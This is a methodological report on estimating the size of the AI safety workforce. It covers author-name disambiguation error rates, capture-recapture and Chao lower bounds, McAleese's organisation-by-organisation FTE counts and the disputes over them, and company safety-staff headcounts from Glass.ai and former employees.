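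Counting only the 9,634 safety authors would therefore drop many of the field's most active people and keep mostly people with one paper. Adding the mixed group gives 13,426, but that total includes ethics researchers who once used a safety keyword. Both totals also use a broad definition of safety. Applying the q of about 0.27 from the previous section reduces the 9,634 to about 2,600.

### How a program decides that two names are one person

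Name disambiguation can wrongly merge two people into one or split one person into two. Merging, also called lumping, can happen when two researchers both publish as "J. Smith", and it makes the number of distinct authors too low. Splitting can happen when a researcher changes her surname or sometimes leaves out a middle initial, and it makes the number too high.

A program can split one person's papers into several groups and also merge different people's papers into one. Cappelli, Colavizza and Peroni (2026), in *A precision-driven evaluation protocol for author name disambiguation*, give an invented example in which six authors share a name and a program sorts their papers into four groups. One author's ten papers are split evenly between two groups, and one of those groups also has three papers by somebody else. Counting the groups gives four people instead of six, even though the program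 has split two authors' papers.

Subramanian, King and colleagues (2021), in *S2AND*, built a matching program for Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for research papers. It works in three steps, as most such programs do:

1. It puts all names with the same surname and first initial into one block and compares names only within a block. This saves a great deal of computing, but the program can never connect papers that someone published under two different surnames.
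2. For each pair of names in a block, it estimates the probability that they belong to the same person. It uses the full names, affiliations, email addresses, co-authors, references, subject matter and dates of the papers, as well as how common the name is. It learns how to weigh these from pairs for which the answer is known.
3. It joins the most similar names into groups, then joins similar groups, and stops when the average distance between groups passes a threshold. Each remaining group counts as one person.

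A stricter threshold produces a higher headcount from the same papers. Cappelli and colleagues argue for a strict one because a profile that mixes two people's work is usually harder to repair than two profiles that split one person's work. That makes sense for a search engine, but it tends to make a headcount too high.

OpenAlex, the open database that supplied most of the papers in the study of company and university research discussed earlier, uses similar evidence. OpenAlex's *Disambiguation* lists six signals: names, co-authors, institutions, topics, citations and ORCID, a registry in which researchers list their own publications. It also reports that OpenAlex gave every author a new identifier in July 2023, so an analyst who combines older and newer data by identifier will count people twice. It adds that OpenAlex files names it can't process under a single "null" author, which makes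 many people look like one.

### Measured error rates

Subramanian and colleagues report accuracy as a B³ score, which they calculate for each paper and then average. For example, the mixed group above has eight papers, five of them by one author who wrote ten in total. Each of those five papers has a precision of 5/8, the share of the group's papers that are by its author, and a recall of 5/10, the share of its author's papers that are in the group. Its score is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.56.

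Their program averaged 90%, compared with 78.4% for Semantic Scholar's system at the time. It did best on a set of mathematics papers (96%) and worst on a set made up mostly of Chinese names (71%). It also did worse on newer papers, which the researchers attribute largely to junior authors with few papers in one of the test sets. AI safety has many recent papers and junior authors, so a program may score below its average there.

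A B³ score doesn't show whether a headcount is too high or too low, because a program that splits one person into several can get the same score as one that merges several people into one. Kim (2018), in *Scale-free collaboration networks*, tests this more directly by matching names in three databases to ORCID records, which show how many different people the names belong to. The percentages in this table are calculated from Kim's counts.

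| Database | People according to ORCID | Matching by algorithm | Surname and all initials | Surname and first initial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP (computer science) | 103,335 | +1.8% | −9.5% | −20.5% |
| MEDLINE (biomedicine) | 130,712 | +5.0% | −11.9% | −16.3% |
| Microsoft Academic Graph (physics) | 136,866 | +30.5% | −16.4% | −20.6% |

All three algorithms overcounted researchers, and both rules based on initials undercounted them. Microsoft's algorithm, a basic version made for a public release, split 22% of authors into more than one person and merged only 1% with someone else. Matching on surname and first initial merged between 26% and 29% of authors, depending on the database.

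The undercount would be worse in a whole database, because the test includes only people with ORCID records, and more people share initials in a larger pool. The risk is smaller in a collection of 1,815 names, except among very common surnames. A person can also check all 1,815 by sorting them by surname and looking up every pair that shares a surname and first initial.

OpenAlex took over Microsoft's data and has since replaced the author matching. Portenoy (2023), in *Announcing the New OpenAlex Author Data*, said the new model helped greatly with splitting, where one person's work is spread across several profiles. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, still found the work of the Nobel-winning economist Claudia Goldin in three separate profiles, even though OpenAlex's homepage suggested her name as a sample search.

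Porter (2026), in *What It Costs to Trust a Source*, compared two databases, OpenAlex and Dimensions, with 30 institutions' publication records for their own staff. OpenAlex gave 35.1% of the researchers more than one identifier, and Dimensions did so for 19.6%. At the OpenAlex rate, 100 researchers would have at least 135 identifiers if duplicates weren't merged. A count from a small collection would be inflated less, because an extra identifier adds to the count only if it appears on one of the collection's papers.

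Porter works for Digital Science, the company that makes Dimensions, so an independent check would be valuable. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (2025) found several identifiers for only 54 of 900 American scholars, or 6%, and none for 108. But it covered only papers in leading journals on which the scholar was the corresponding author, so it had fewer papers per person and fewer chances to find one person's work split across identifiers.

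OpenAlex also merges different people under one identifier. Porter found 137,947 OpenAlex identifiers linked to more than 40 institutions each, far more than one career could plausibly include, compared with 4,166 in Dimensions. Merging and splitting partly cancel out in a total, but merging affects common names most. Porter expects such names to cluster by country, so a comparison of countries could be wrong even if the worldwide total were about right.

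Splitting can also make a field appear to grow, because an analyst who treats every new identifier as a new researcher will count some existing researchers again when they publish new work. Between October 2025 and September 2026, OpenAlex credited only 79% of a large sample of new works by established researchers to the right person. About two-thirds of the rest, or roughly 14% of the sample, were under identifiers that OpenAlex had created since November 2025.

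### Authors who appear once

Even with perfect matching, most names in a large collection appear only once. In Roytburg and Miller's data, 78% of authors have a single paper. *MASLD and sarcopenia research (2012–2025)* reports a share of more than 85% in a narrow medical field.

Price and Gürsey, in *Studies in Scientometrics I*, followed 506 authors from 1964 to 1970. They classed 281 (56%) as transient and only 19 (4%) as continuant, meaning they kept publishing throughout. Using terms from population studies, they called an author's arrival a birth, a departure a death, and the transients' quick exit "infant mortality".

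A much larger study found an even smaller core. *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce* (Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans, 2014) counted 15,153,100 author identifiers in the Scopus database for 1996 to 2011. Only 150,608 of them, about 1%, had published in all 16 years, but they accounted for 41.7% of all papers. Missing a single year excluded someone, so the share of people with long research careers must be higher than 1%. The core also looks smaller when one researcher's papers are split between two identifiers, because neither identifier may have a paper in every year.

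A headcount is difficult because people appear once for very different reasons. A student may have left research after one paper, while a company engineer may work on safety full-time and rarely publish. Others work mainly in another field. *Transient and continuant authors in a research field* found that "one-timers" who soon moved on to another subject wrote most of the growing literature on terrorism. Such people may publish steadily on other topics.

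Roytburg and Miller left one-paper authors out of their network analysis, which reduced 20,690 people to 4,564. This is reasonable for studying collaboration, but a headcount done this way would omit nearly everyone who had just joined the field. A better method is to look up a random sample of the one-paper authors. If 20 out of 100 currently work in the field, about 3,200 of the 16,126 would belong in the headcount, with a typical sampling error of about 650.

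### How long a period to count

A longer period raises p and lowers q by amounts that depend on how often people publish and how quickly they leave. Suppose a field always has 300 members. Each has a 50% chance of publishing in any year, and at the end of each year a fifth of them leave and newcomers replace them.

| Period ending now | Distinct authors | Authors still in the field | Membership rate, q | Coverage rate, p |
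|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 150 | 150 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 years | 306 | 234 | 76% | 78% |
| 5 years | 415 | 247 | 60% | 82% |
| 10 years | 667 | 250 | 37% | 83% |

The number of authors more than quadruples even though the field stays the same size. Extending the period from three years to ten adds 361 authors, of whom only 16 are current members. The three-year count is almost exactly right only because 72 departed authors roughly offset 66 members who haven't published.

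The students' collection covers 11 years, so many of its 1,815 authors may have left the field. Rapid growth reduces this problem, since most people in a fast-growing field arrived recently. But the students chose landmark papers, which probably include a larger share of old papers than the field's output as a whole.

### Estimating the people on neither list

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, capture-recapture, works with lists of names. If list 1 has n1 names, list 2 has n2 and m people are on both, the estimated total is

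N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose one list has 600 names, a second has 400, and 160 names are on both. The first list then includes 40% of the people on the second. If it also includes 40% of everyone else, its 600 names are 40% of the field, so the field has 1,500 people. The two lists together name only 840 of them. Chance alone would typically put the estimate off by about 80 people. The US Census Bureau used the same reasoning to check its coverage, with a second survey as the second list.

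The formula requires that being on one list doesn't affect anyone's chance of being on the other, that everyone has the same chance of being on a given list, that nobody joins or leaves between the lists, and that the analyst matches every name correctly. Author lists break all four conditions. The next table shows how this affects the example when the true number is 1,500.

| What goes wrong | Effect on the lists | Estimate |
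|---|---|---|
| Different spellings hide 40 of the people on both lists | m falls to 120 | 2,000 |
| The analyst mistakes 40 pairs of namesakes for the same people | m rises to 200 | 1,200 |
| List 1 also has 100 visitors from other fields, none of them on list 2 | n1 rises to 700 | 1,750 |
| A quarter of the field leaves between the lists and newcomers replace them | m falls to 120 | 2,000 |
| 300 prolific people have an 80% chance of being on each list, and the other 1,200 have a 20% chance | n1 and n2 are 480, m is 240 | 960 |

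Prolific authors are the hardest problem to avoid. They tend to be on every list, which makes the lists seem more complete than they are and the estimate too low. If the lists come from separate communities, the estimate will be too high. Lists of conference authors and forum writers, for example, may share few names because people choose one outlet or the other. Papers also add whole teams at a time, which makes the sampling error larger than the usual calculation suggests.

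For example, Meta's author lists for Llama 2 and Llama 3 have 68 and 557 names, with about 50 in common, so the formula gives roughly 760 people at Meta who might have worked on the models. People who worked on Llama 2 were probably more likely than their colleagues to work on Llama 3, which would make 760 too low. But some of the 18 or so who don't reappear may have left Meta, which would make the estimate too high.

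With a single collection, an analyst can use repeat sightings instead. If S is the number of distinct authors, f1 the number with exactly one paper and f2 the number with exactly two, the statistician Anne Chao's lower bound for the whole population is

S + f1² / (2 × f2)

The second term estimates f0, the number of people with no papers in the collection. Suppose each person publishes at random with their own average number of papers, λ. The expected values of f0, f1 and f2 are then the sums, over everyone, of e^−λ, λe^−λ and λ²e^−λ/2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these expected values satisfy f1² ≤ f0 × 2f2, so f0 ≥ f1² / (2 × f2). The two sides are equal only if everyone has the same λ, so differences in productivity make the true number higher than the bound.

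Suppose a collection has 600 authors, 360 with one paper and 120 with two. The lower bound is 600 + 360² / 240 = 1,140. If a program wrongly splits 30 of the two-paper authors into 60 one-paper authors, the collection appears to have 630 authors, 420 with one paper and 90 with two, and the bound becomes 630 + 420² / 180 = 1,610. The 30 errors add 470 people to the bound, which may now exceed the true number.

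The formula more than doubles the author count from Roytburg and Miller. They report f1, the number of authors with one paper, as 16,126. They don't report f2, the number with exactly two, but it can't be more than the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Even at that maximum, the formula adds about 28,500 unseen people to the 20,690 authors, for a total of about 49,200. A smaller f2 would give a larger total.

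The estimate of at least 49,200 is closer to the number of people who might have written one AI safety or ethics paper at some point in six years than to the number working in the field. Departed students and visitors count as one-paper authors, which raises the formula's estimate of how many similar people were missed. The total also excludes staff who never publish, because people with no chance of being an author don't affect f1 or f2. Replacing one of two author lists with a staff directory would help, since a directory can include people who have never written a paper.

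## Counting AI safety staff organisation by organisation

Counting by organisation avoids much of the trouble with author names. The analyst lists the organisations that work on AI safety, estimates the staff of each and adds up the results. Stephen McAleese used this method to put the field at about 400 full-time equivalents (FTE) in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) and about 1,100 in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025). He later corrected the 2025 estimate, but the total barely changed.

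| | 2022 | 2025, first version | 2025, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical organisations | 21 | 68 | 67 |
| Technical FTE | 277 | 620 | 604 |
| Non-technical organisations | 12 | 45 | 49 |
| Non-technical FTE | 86 | 489 | 500 |
| Total FTE | 363 | 1,109 | 1,104 |

Non-technical work here means policy, governance, strategy and advocacy. The 2022 FTE figures include 90 people whom McAleese placed outside the named organisations. He rounded that year's totals up to 300 and 100, which raised them by about a tenth.

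### Where author lists enter the count

For his 2022 count, McAleese preferred web pages that list an organisation's researchers, followed by information from people who worked there, then publications, and finally LinkedIn. For DeepMind and OpenAI, he collected safety publications and counted the distinct authors. He also looked up everyone who had posted on the Alignment Forum in about six months. About 80 of them, including independent researchers, students and participants in training programmes, worked at none of the listed organisations, and he entered them as "Other". The DeepMind, OpenAI and "Other" rows contain 120 of the 277 technical researchers, so up to 43% of the apparent staff count may rest on author lists.

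McAleese found organisations for his 2025 count using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web, and then visited their websites. He explains in the comments on the LessWrong version of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that he checked each organisation's team page, LinkedIn page, output, and the people associated with it. The final number was "an intuitive guess based on this information". For large companies such as Google DeepMind, he relied partly on research agendas and publications.

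Many of the round figures are probably guesses. Of the 25 technical organisations with ten or more FTE, 20 have a figure that ends in 0 or 5, although only about a fifth of real staff counts would. METR's 31 and Apollo Research's 19 look like counts from a team page, while Google DeepMind's 30 and Anthropic's 40 look like estimates.

An estimate based on publications needs the same corrections for membership and coverage as other author counts. The 2025 table lists a combined 90 technical FTE for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. If the true number were twice that, the technical total would be 15% higher. A 2026 count of staff at four AI companies is a more direct check on these rows.

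McAleese gave a 95% interval for each row in 2022, but none in 2025. He added up the lower ends and the upper ends separately to get a range of 99 to 558 technical researchers. If the errors in different rows were independent, many would cancel, and the range would be closer to 200 to 375. The wider range may still be more realistic, because a mistaken idea of who counts as a safety researcher would make every row too high or every row too low.

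### What insiders said about the numbers

Readers who knew particular organisations disputed several rows, both in McAleese's 2025 estimate and in an older count by someone else.

| Organisation | Count | Figure listed | Reader's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | 2025, technical | 10 | 18 |
| Google DeepMind | 2025, technical | 30 | More than 40 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 2025, non-technical | 25 | About 6 |
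| MIRI | Older count | 40 | 9 on the research staff page |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Older count | 34 | 4 in the AI safety group |

A CHAI staff member estimated its technical staff at 18 FTE and noted that the centre's website also lists people who don't work on safety. A member of the Leverhulme Centre thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people counted there were relevant, since the centre also studies AI ethics and the humanities. McAleese replied that he could lower the Leverhulme figure, but the corrected edition still has 25 for Leverhulme and 10 for CHAI.

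Changing the three 2025 rows to the readers' figures would add 18 technical FTE and remove 19 non-technical FTE, leaving the total almost the same. That is some reason to trust a total more than the individual rows, but three rows out of more than a hundred are too few to show that errors cancel throughout.

If the insider is right, the Leverhulme row also overstates growth. In 2022, a reader persuaded McAleese to cut the centre's figure from 10 to 5 and then to 4, so the centre would have grown from 4 to about 6 in three years, rather than to 25. The same reader persuaded him to delete BERI and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The first draft had listed 15 people between them, but the reader knew of no full-time non-technical researchers at either.

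The first version of the 2025 table listed Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 FTE, and the current version lists it once, with 30. McAleese said the duplicate was a mistake after a reader asked whether the two rows separated the core team from hackathon volunteers. The correction reduced active technical FTE from 620 to 604. The total printed under the table is still 645, but the rows now add up to 629, including 25 FTE at three organisations that have closed.

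The older count was wrong for different reasons. Its compiler had included the Future of Humanity Institute's research scholars because he expected their programme to grow, which it didn't. For MIRI, he had relied on people with connections there, who said it had many more staff than its team page showed. One reader thought the right number was between 9 and 40. Some of the difference wasn't error, because the older count included strategy and policy staff, while the reader who objected was counting only technical researchers. MIRI's researchers couldn't be reliably counted from author lists either, since it no longer published its research by default.

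### People at safety organisations or people doing safety work

The CHAI member's main objection was that the 2025 estimate counts people at AI safety organisations, who are fewer than the people working on AI safety. Many academics work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation, some of them more or less full-time. Some people at safety organisations don't work on safety, but the CHAI member expected the undercount to be larger than the overcount.

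McAleese agreed that he was using staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the field. He gave the example of a researcher who splits their time between testing language models on ordinary benchmarks and developing alignment methods, whom his estimate would leave out. He said he might add an "other" category for such people. The 2022 edition had one, with 80 technical researchers, so the two editions don't cover quite the same population. The technical count rose from 277 to 604, or 2.2-fold, but the rise is about threefold if the 80 are excluded from the 2022 total, leaving 197. Some of the 80 were in programmes such as MATS, which has its own row in 2025, so the fairest comparison is somewhere between the two.

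These figures also aren't FTE figures in the OECD's sense, because they leave out part-time researchers instead of including the fraction of the year each one spends on safety. If 1,000 researchers each spent a fifth of their time on safety, omitting them would lower the headcount by 1,000 and the FTE figure by 200. The dispute therefore matters more for a headcount than for an FTE figure.

The headcount formula can be adapted to an organisational count. Let S be the number of full-time-equivalent staff at the listed organisations, q the share of their working time spent on AI safety, and p the share of all AI safety work done at those organisations. The field's total is S × q / p. McAleese tried to account for q by guessing what fraction of the staff worked on safety, but adding up the rows without correcting for p assumes that p is 1.

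Several readers' comments suggest that p is lower. They pointed to missing Chinese research institutes, "responsible AI" programmes at American universities and dozens of other organisations that do some safety work. Only 16% of the 2026 safety papers in the conference dataset described earlier had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. This figure can't simply replace p, because it is a share of papers rather than of working time, but it supports the CHAI member's view that a list of organisations misses many people.

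Whether some of these additions count depends on the definition of AI safety. The 2022 estimate covered only work meant to reduce existential risk from advanced AI. The 2025 edition covers misuse and security as well as misalignment, and its largest non-technical row is the European AI Office, with 50 FTE. An analyst who added every university group working on responsible AI would be measuring a broader field than the 2022 estimate covered.

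### Why the 2016 figure more than doubled

One reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had risen between editions. The 2022 edition implied that fewer than 50 people worked on technical AI safety in 2016, while the 2025 edition implied more than 100. The reader suggested that McAleese kept finding organisations that had existed for years, so his latest figure was probably also too low. Judging from past revisions, the reader thought the true number might be 50% to 100% higher, which would mean about 900 to 1,200 technical FTE instead of 604.

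McAleese replied that he had added organisations but had also changed how he reconstructed past staff numbers. The 2022 model assumed that each organisation grew linearly from its founding to its current size, whereas the 2025 model assumes each has always been its current size. Google DeepMind therefore has 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. McAleese accepted another reader's criticism that the resulting figure of about 50 FTE for 2015 was too high, as that reader remembered at most 30.

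The change of model accounts for the whole increase in 2016. The next table applies both models to the organisations in each edition that were founded by 2016.

| List of organisations | 2016 FTE, constant size | 2016 FTE, straight-line growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 edition | 110 | About 25 |
| 2025 edition | 108 | About 26 |

The two lists give nearly the same answer under either model, so the 2016 revision is no evidence that McAleese had missed organisations. The constant-size model also makes growth look slower, because it counts people who joined later as if they were there in the early years. This probably helps explain why the 2025 edition gives a growth rate of 21% a year for technical staff, compared with 28% in 2022.

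### Correcting for organisations found late

Comparing the names in the two editions gives better evidence on late discovery. The 2025 table lists 39 technical organisations founded in 2022 or earlier, and 20 of them are missing from the 2022 table. Those 20 have 143 of the group's 386 FTE in the 2025 table, so the organisations already listed in 2022 have the other 63%.

If the 2025 list is equally incomplete, a correction divides its total by the same share:

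604 / 0.63 ≈ 960 technical FTE

The 2022 list had 19 of the 39 organisations, or 49%. Dividing by that share would give about 1,240 FTE, which is too high because the missing organisations were smaller, averaging seven FTE compared with 13 for those on the list.

The method resembles the correction that epidemiologists make for cases reported late. If 63% of cases usually arrive by the first deadline, they can estimate the eventual total by dividing the early count by 0.63. For AI safety organisations, the correction requires several assumptions:

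- The 2025 search was no better than the one in 2022. McAleese had an AI search tool and data from Ryan Kidd of MATS for the later edition, so he probably missed less, and 960 would then be too high.
- The 2025 list now includes every organisation that existed in 2022. Readers named others that it lacks, so the 2022 list may have had less than 63%, and the correction would then be too small.
- Every organisation worked on safety from its founding date. If a university group began in 2018 but took up safety in 2024, the 2022 edition was right to leave it out.
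- The people at the missing organisations weren't elsewhere in the 2022 count. At least some were, because the "Other" row included MATS participants. Treating MATS as already found raises the share to 68% and lowers the corrected total to about 890 FTE.
- The definition of safety stayed the same. If McAleese used a broader one in 2025, some of the organisations he appears to have discovered late were ones he would previously have excluded.

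University groups account for at least 75 of the 143 missing FTE, including 20 at the Stanford Center for AI Safety and 12 in David Bau's interpretability group. An organisation's age made little difference, as the 2022 list lacked 13 of the 25 organisations founded by 2021 and seven of the 14 founded in 2022. A correction based only on founding date would therefore miss the main pattern, that university groups are harder to find than dedicated safety organisations. Estimating a separate share for each kind of organisation would be better, although 39 organisations are too few to do this precisely.

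The correction also can't account for researchers who will never appear on a list of organisations. A lone AI safety researcher in a large computer science department may still be missing ten years later. To count these researchers, the analyst needs a different source, such as conference papers.

### AI Watch and the 80,000 Hours estimates

AI Watch, a website developed by Issa Rice, tracks people and organisations associated with AI safety. Being listed means only that a person or organisation belongs to the AI safety community or claims to work on safety. For companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, Rice tries to add only the people who work on safety, but adds everyone if he can't tell who does. This rule could greatly inflate the count, but only for companies that don't identify their safety staff.

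The database also has gaps. A commenter on McAleese's 2022 estimate couldn't find several MATS mentors or four organisations in it, including the Alignment Research Center. The last update to the project's public files was in January 2026, when the project had 138 open issues, according to Ecosyste.ms' *AI Watch and Org Watch*.

80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, used AI Watch for an early estimate of 300 people working to reduce existential risk from AI. In December 2022, it combined three sources and raised the estimate to 400, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000.

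| Source | Technical FTE | Governance and strategy FTE |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 | 151 |
| Method adapted from the older count's compiler | 580 | 100 |
| McAleese's 2022 estimate, slightly adjusted | 267 | 81 |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the three numbers' product, and it gives less weight to one very high figure than an ordinary average does. The two means add up to 419. This is close to McAleese's own figure of 400, but it is not independent confirmation because his estimate was one of the three inputs. The highest technical figure, 580, came from a method that included an allowance for academic computer science, which the CHAI member said a list of organisations would miss.

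80,000 Hours also estimated that about 800 people worked in complementary roles (mean 770, 90% interval 2 to 2,357). Including them would have tripled the total to 1,200. Comparing that total with the 1,100 FTE in 2025 would make the field appear to shrink slightly, but only because the 1,200 includes support staff and the 1,100 mostly doesn't.

More recently, 80,000 Hours estimated that a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI. This covers more than its earlier estimate, which was limited to direct work on preventing an existential catastrophe. Even on the narrower subject of power-seeking AI, its *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* treats information security, liability law and whistleblower protection as relevant, along with technical research. A few thousand people could easily be consistent with 1,100 FTE if many work part-time or outside the listed organisations.

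### The Google Scholar tag

Researchers can add subject tags to their Google Scholar profiles. McAleese found about 45 profiles tagged "AI governance" in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025, and took this as evidence of growth. This nearly sevenfold rise is similar to the sixfold rise in his estimate of non-technical FTE.

The tag is a poor basis for a headcount because people choose it themselves. A law professor who has worked on regulation for years can add it when the subject becomes popular, which increases the number of tagged profiles without adding anyone to the field. The tag doesn't show how much time people spend on AI governance, and advocates who never publish have little reason to create a profile.

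The list of people with the Google Scholar tag is more useful as a second list for checking McAleese's count. In 2022, about eight of the 45 people with the tag worked outside the organisations he had listed, so those organisations employed roughly 82% of them. His table gave these organisations 76 non-technical FTE. If they employed the same share of the whole field, its total would be 76 / 0.82, or about 93 FTE, compared with his estimate of 86. The agreement is encouraging, but people with a Scholar profile are probably easier to find through organisations than people without one. Repeating the comparison with the 300 profiles from 2025 would be an easy way to test the newer list.

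### Fellowships and the lack of a 2026 total

Short research fellowships can add far more to a yearly headcount than to an FTE total. A spring 2026 forecast puts the number of people finishing technical AI safety fellowships that year at 2,000 to 2,500. If each fellowship takes three months of full-time work, these fellows would add 2,000 to 2,500 to the headcount but only 500 to 625 to the FTE total.

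| Measure | Fellows counted |
|---|---|
| Everyone who takes part during the year | 2,000 to 2,500 |
| Average number taking part on any one date | 500 to 625 |
| Annual FTE | 500 to 625 |

Even the FTE figure would be about as large as McAleese's technical total for 2025. If the fellowships took only ten hours a week, the FTE figure would fall to about 125 to 156. Each fellow would then spend about 6% of a working year on research, too little to count under the OECD's rules. The graduate count may also include some people twice, because a person can finish two fellowships in a year.

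The 2025 table lists only 20 FTE for MATS and 10 for the London Initiative for AI Safety and related programmes, so it can't include fellows in anything like the numbers expected for 2026. Adding all of the 2026 graduates to the table's 604 technical FTE would give a total four or five times as high, but it would combine a count of people with a measure of working time.

MATS reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If the same were true of all fellowships, 1,600 to 2,000 people would join the field in 2026, whereas McAleese's technical total grew by an average of about 109 FTE a year from 2022 to 2025. Faster growth might explain some of the difference, but MATS is unusually selective, and employers report a shortage of senior researchers to supervise new ones. It seems more likely that a much smaller share of all fellows quickly find full-time safety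 jobs.

There seems to be no comparable organisation-by-organisation total for 2026. A review of hiring in the field in spring 2026 listed a reliable count of full-time AI safety workers among the missing data. An analyst can update the 2025 list by checking current staff pages and adding new organisations, but should also look for older organisations that the list missed, because otherwise the next edition will again mix growth in the field with improvements in the search.

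## Safety staff at four AI companies and the ratio to all AI researchers

McAleese estimated safety staff at the largest AI companies partly from their research agendas and publications. Staff profiles offer a way to check such estimates without starting from papers. Olson (2026) tried to count the safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI for a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. The companies declined to provide figures, so Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to investigate.

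### Who is in the count of 373

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It identified 373 people at the four companies who worked full-time on making AI safe and trustworthy, according to the full column, which Mint also ran. They made up about 3.4% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic employed 119 of them, and the other three companies employed the remaining 254.

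Glass.ai defined safety work broadly. It counted people who align AI tools with human values, keep them secure, or stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis. It also counted people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay people for reporting flaws). Bug bounty participants are often outsiders who look for flaws in their spare time, so some of the 373 may be neither full-time nor employees. The column doesn't give their number.

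OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic replied that the estimates were too low, but again declined to give their own. Anthropic said safety was part of all its key teams and that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI. Google DeepMind also described safety work across the company, and OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams. xAI didn't respond.

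The companies have a reason to prefer a high number, but their objection is plausible, and Olson agrees that the search probably missed people. A count of full-time staff also leaves out part-time work. Anthropic's reply is a stronger objection because it refers to people whose "day job" is reducing risk, and a full-time count should have included them.

### Why one count has 40 people at Anthropic and the other 119

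McAleese's table, from September 2025, has much lower figures.

| Company | Technical FTE, 2025 | Non-technical FTE, 2025 | Glass.ai, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | No row | 119 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 | Not given |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 | Not given |
| xAI | No row | No row | Not given |
| Total | 85 | 20 | 373 |

Growth during the six months between the two counts probably explains little of the difference. At the 21% annual growth that McAleese estimated for technical safety staff, Anthropic's 40 would have become 44, and the Glass.ai figure is 2.7 times that. Anthropic may have grown much faster than the field, but even doubling its safety staff in six months would give only 80.

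The remaining difference between the two counts must come from their definitions and methods. In the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese says he included teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. Someone who protects Claude from hackers or studies its effect on users' mental health could be in Glass.ai's count but not in his. Because he relied partly on publications, he could also easily miss a team that fits his definition but seldom publishes. He acknowledged he might be undercounting safety staff at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

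The published totals don't show how much each cause contributes. With Glass.ai's list of names, an analyst could apply McAleese's definition to the 119 people at Anthropic. If about 44 qualified, the difference in definitions would explain nearly all of the remaining gap. If 100 did, most of the gap would come from people McAleese's method missed.

### Team sizes from people close to the companies

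Former employees sometimes give figures that the companies don't. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI from 2022 to April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that only about 16 were left by August. He had left by then, so the second figure presumably came from former colleagues. That figure is close to McAleese's 15 for 2025, and both are based on a narrow definition of safety.

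Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, gave earlier figures for three companies:

- OpenAI had about 7 people on its scalable alignment team, out of about 400 employees.
- DeepMind had perhaps 10 to 20 people on scalable alignment, out of more than 1,000.
- Anthropic had roughly 20 to 30 on alignment and interpretability, out of somewhat over 100.

Scalable alignment means keeping AI systems under control once they are too capable for people to check their work. Aschenbrenner said he didn't have good numbers for DeepMind, and his figure for Anthropic is also a rough guess. The OpenAI figures, in order, are 7, 30, 16 and 15. The apparent fourfold growth from 7 to 30 could be due entirely to a change of definition, because the 7 are one team and the 30 are everyone working on AGI safety.

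None of these is an official figure, and there seems to be no newer count of the companies' safety staff than Glass.ai's.

### Checking author lists against staff profiles

Staff profiles can help even when their total is unreliable, because they provide the independent list needed to calculate a coverage rate. Suppose Anthropic's safety papers have 90 distinct authors who work there, and 60 of them are on Glass.ai's list of 119. The author lists then cover 60 / 119, or about half, of that list. Dividing 90 by that share gives an estimate of about 180 safety staff.

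The estimate of 180 would be too low if researchers who publish are also more likely to describe their safety work online. It would be too high if many of the 119 people were bug bounty participants, who rarely write papers and so reduce the apparent coverage. Looking up each person's role before comparing the lists would fix only the second problem.

As with the Google Scholar tag, a count based on profiles can rise because people describe themselves differently. The State of AI (2026) points out that the property firm CBRE's count of workers with AI skills rose 131% in two years, while the wider technology labour market grew about 3%. Some of those workers had probably learned new skills, and others may have added a fashionable term to their profiles.

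### Where the ratio of 300 to 100,000 came from

Aschenbrenner also compared 300 alignment researchers with 100,000 "ML capabilities researchers", meaning people who make machine learning systems more powerful. He rounded the ratio to 300 to 1.

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* attributes the 300 to "a recent post" that estimated the number of full-time technical AI safety researchers. This was very probably McAleese's 2022 count by organisation. The 100,000 has a much weaker basis. Aschenbrenner noted that 30,000 people had attended the ICML conference in 2021, and thought it plausible that at least 100,000 people worked on AI research. He didn't explain how he got from 30,000 to 100,000.

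Even the 30,000 is a poor starting point. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2025) attributes that year's spike in ICML attendance to the conference being held online, which often attracts a larger audience. Students and engineers can watch without doing research, and many researchers don't attend, so the number of attendees is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of researchers.

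The ratio also compares 300 FTE with a headcount of 100,000, which has no minimum for time spent on research. If those 100,000 people spent half their time on research, they would be 50,000 FTE and the ratio would be 167 to 1. The opening summary calls all 100,000 "capabilities researchers", but the main text describes them as everyone working on machine learning or AI, which would include a biologist who develops models of proteins.

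The ratio is quite different when both counts come from the same record. In the AI Safety Research Tracker, roughly 1 in 100 conference papers was about safety in 2022, and 1 in 16 in 2025. These are shares of papers, not people, but the same classifier sorted the safety papers from the rest.

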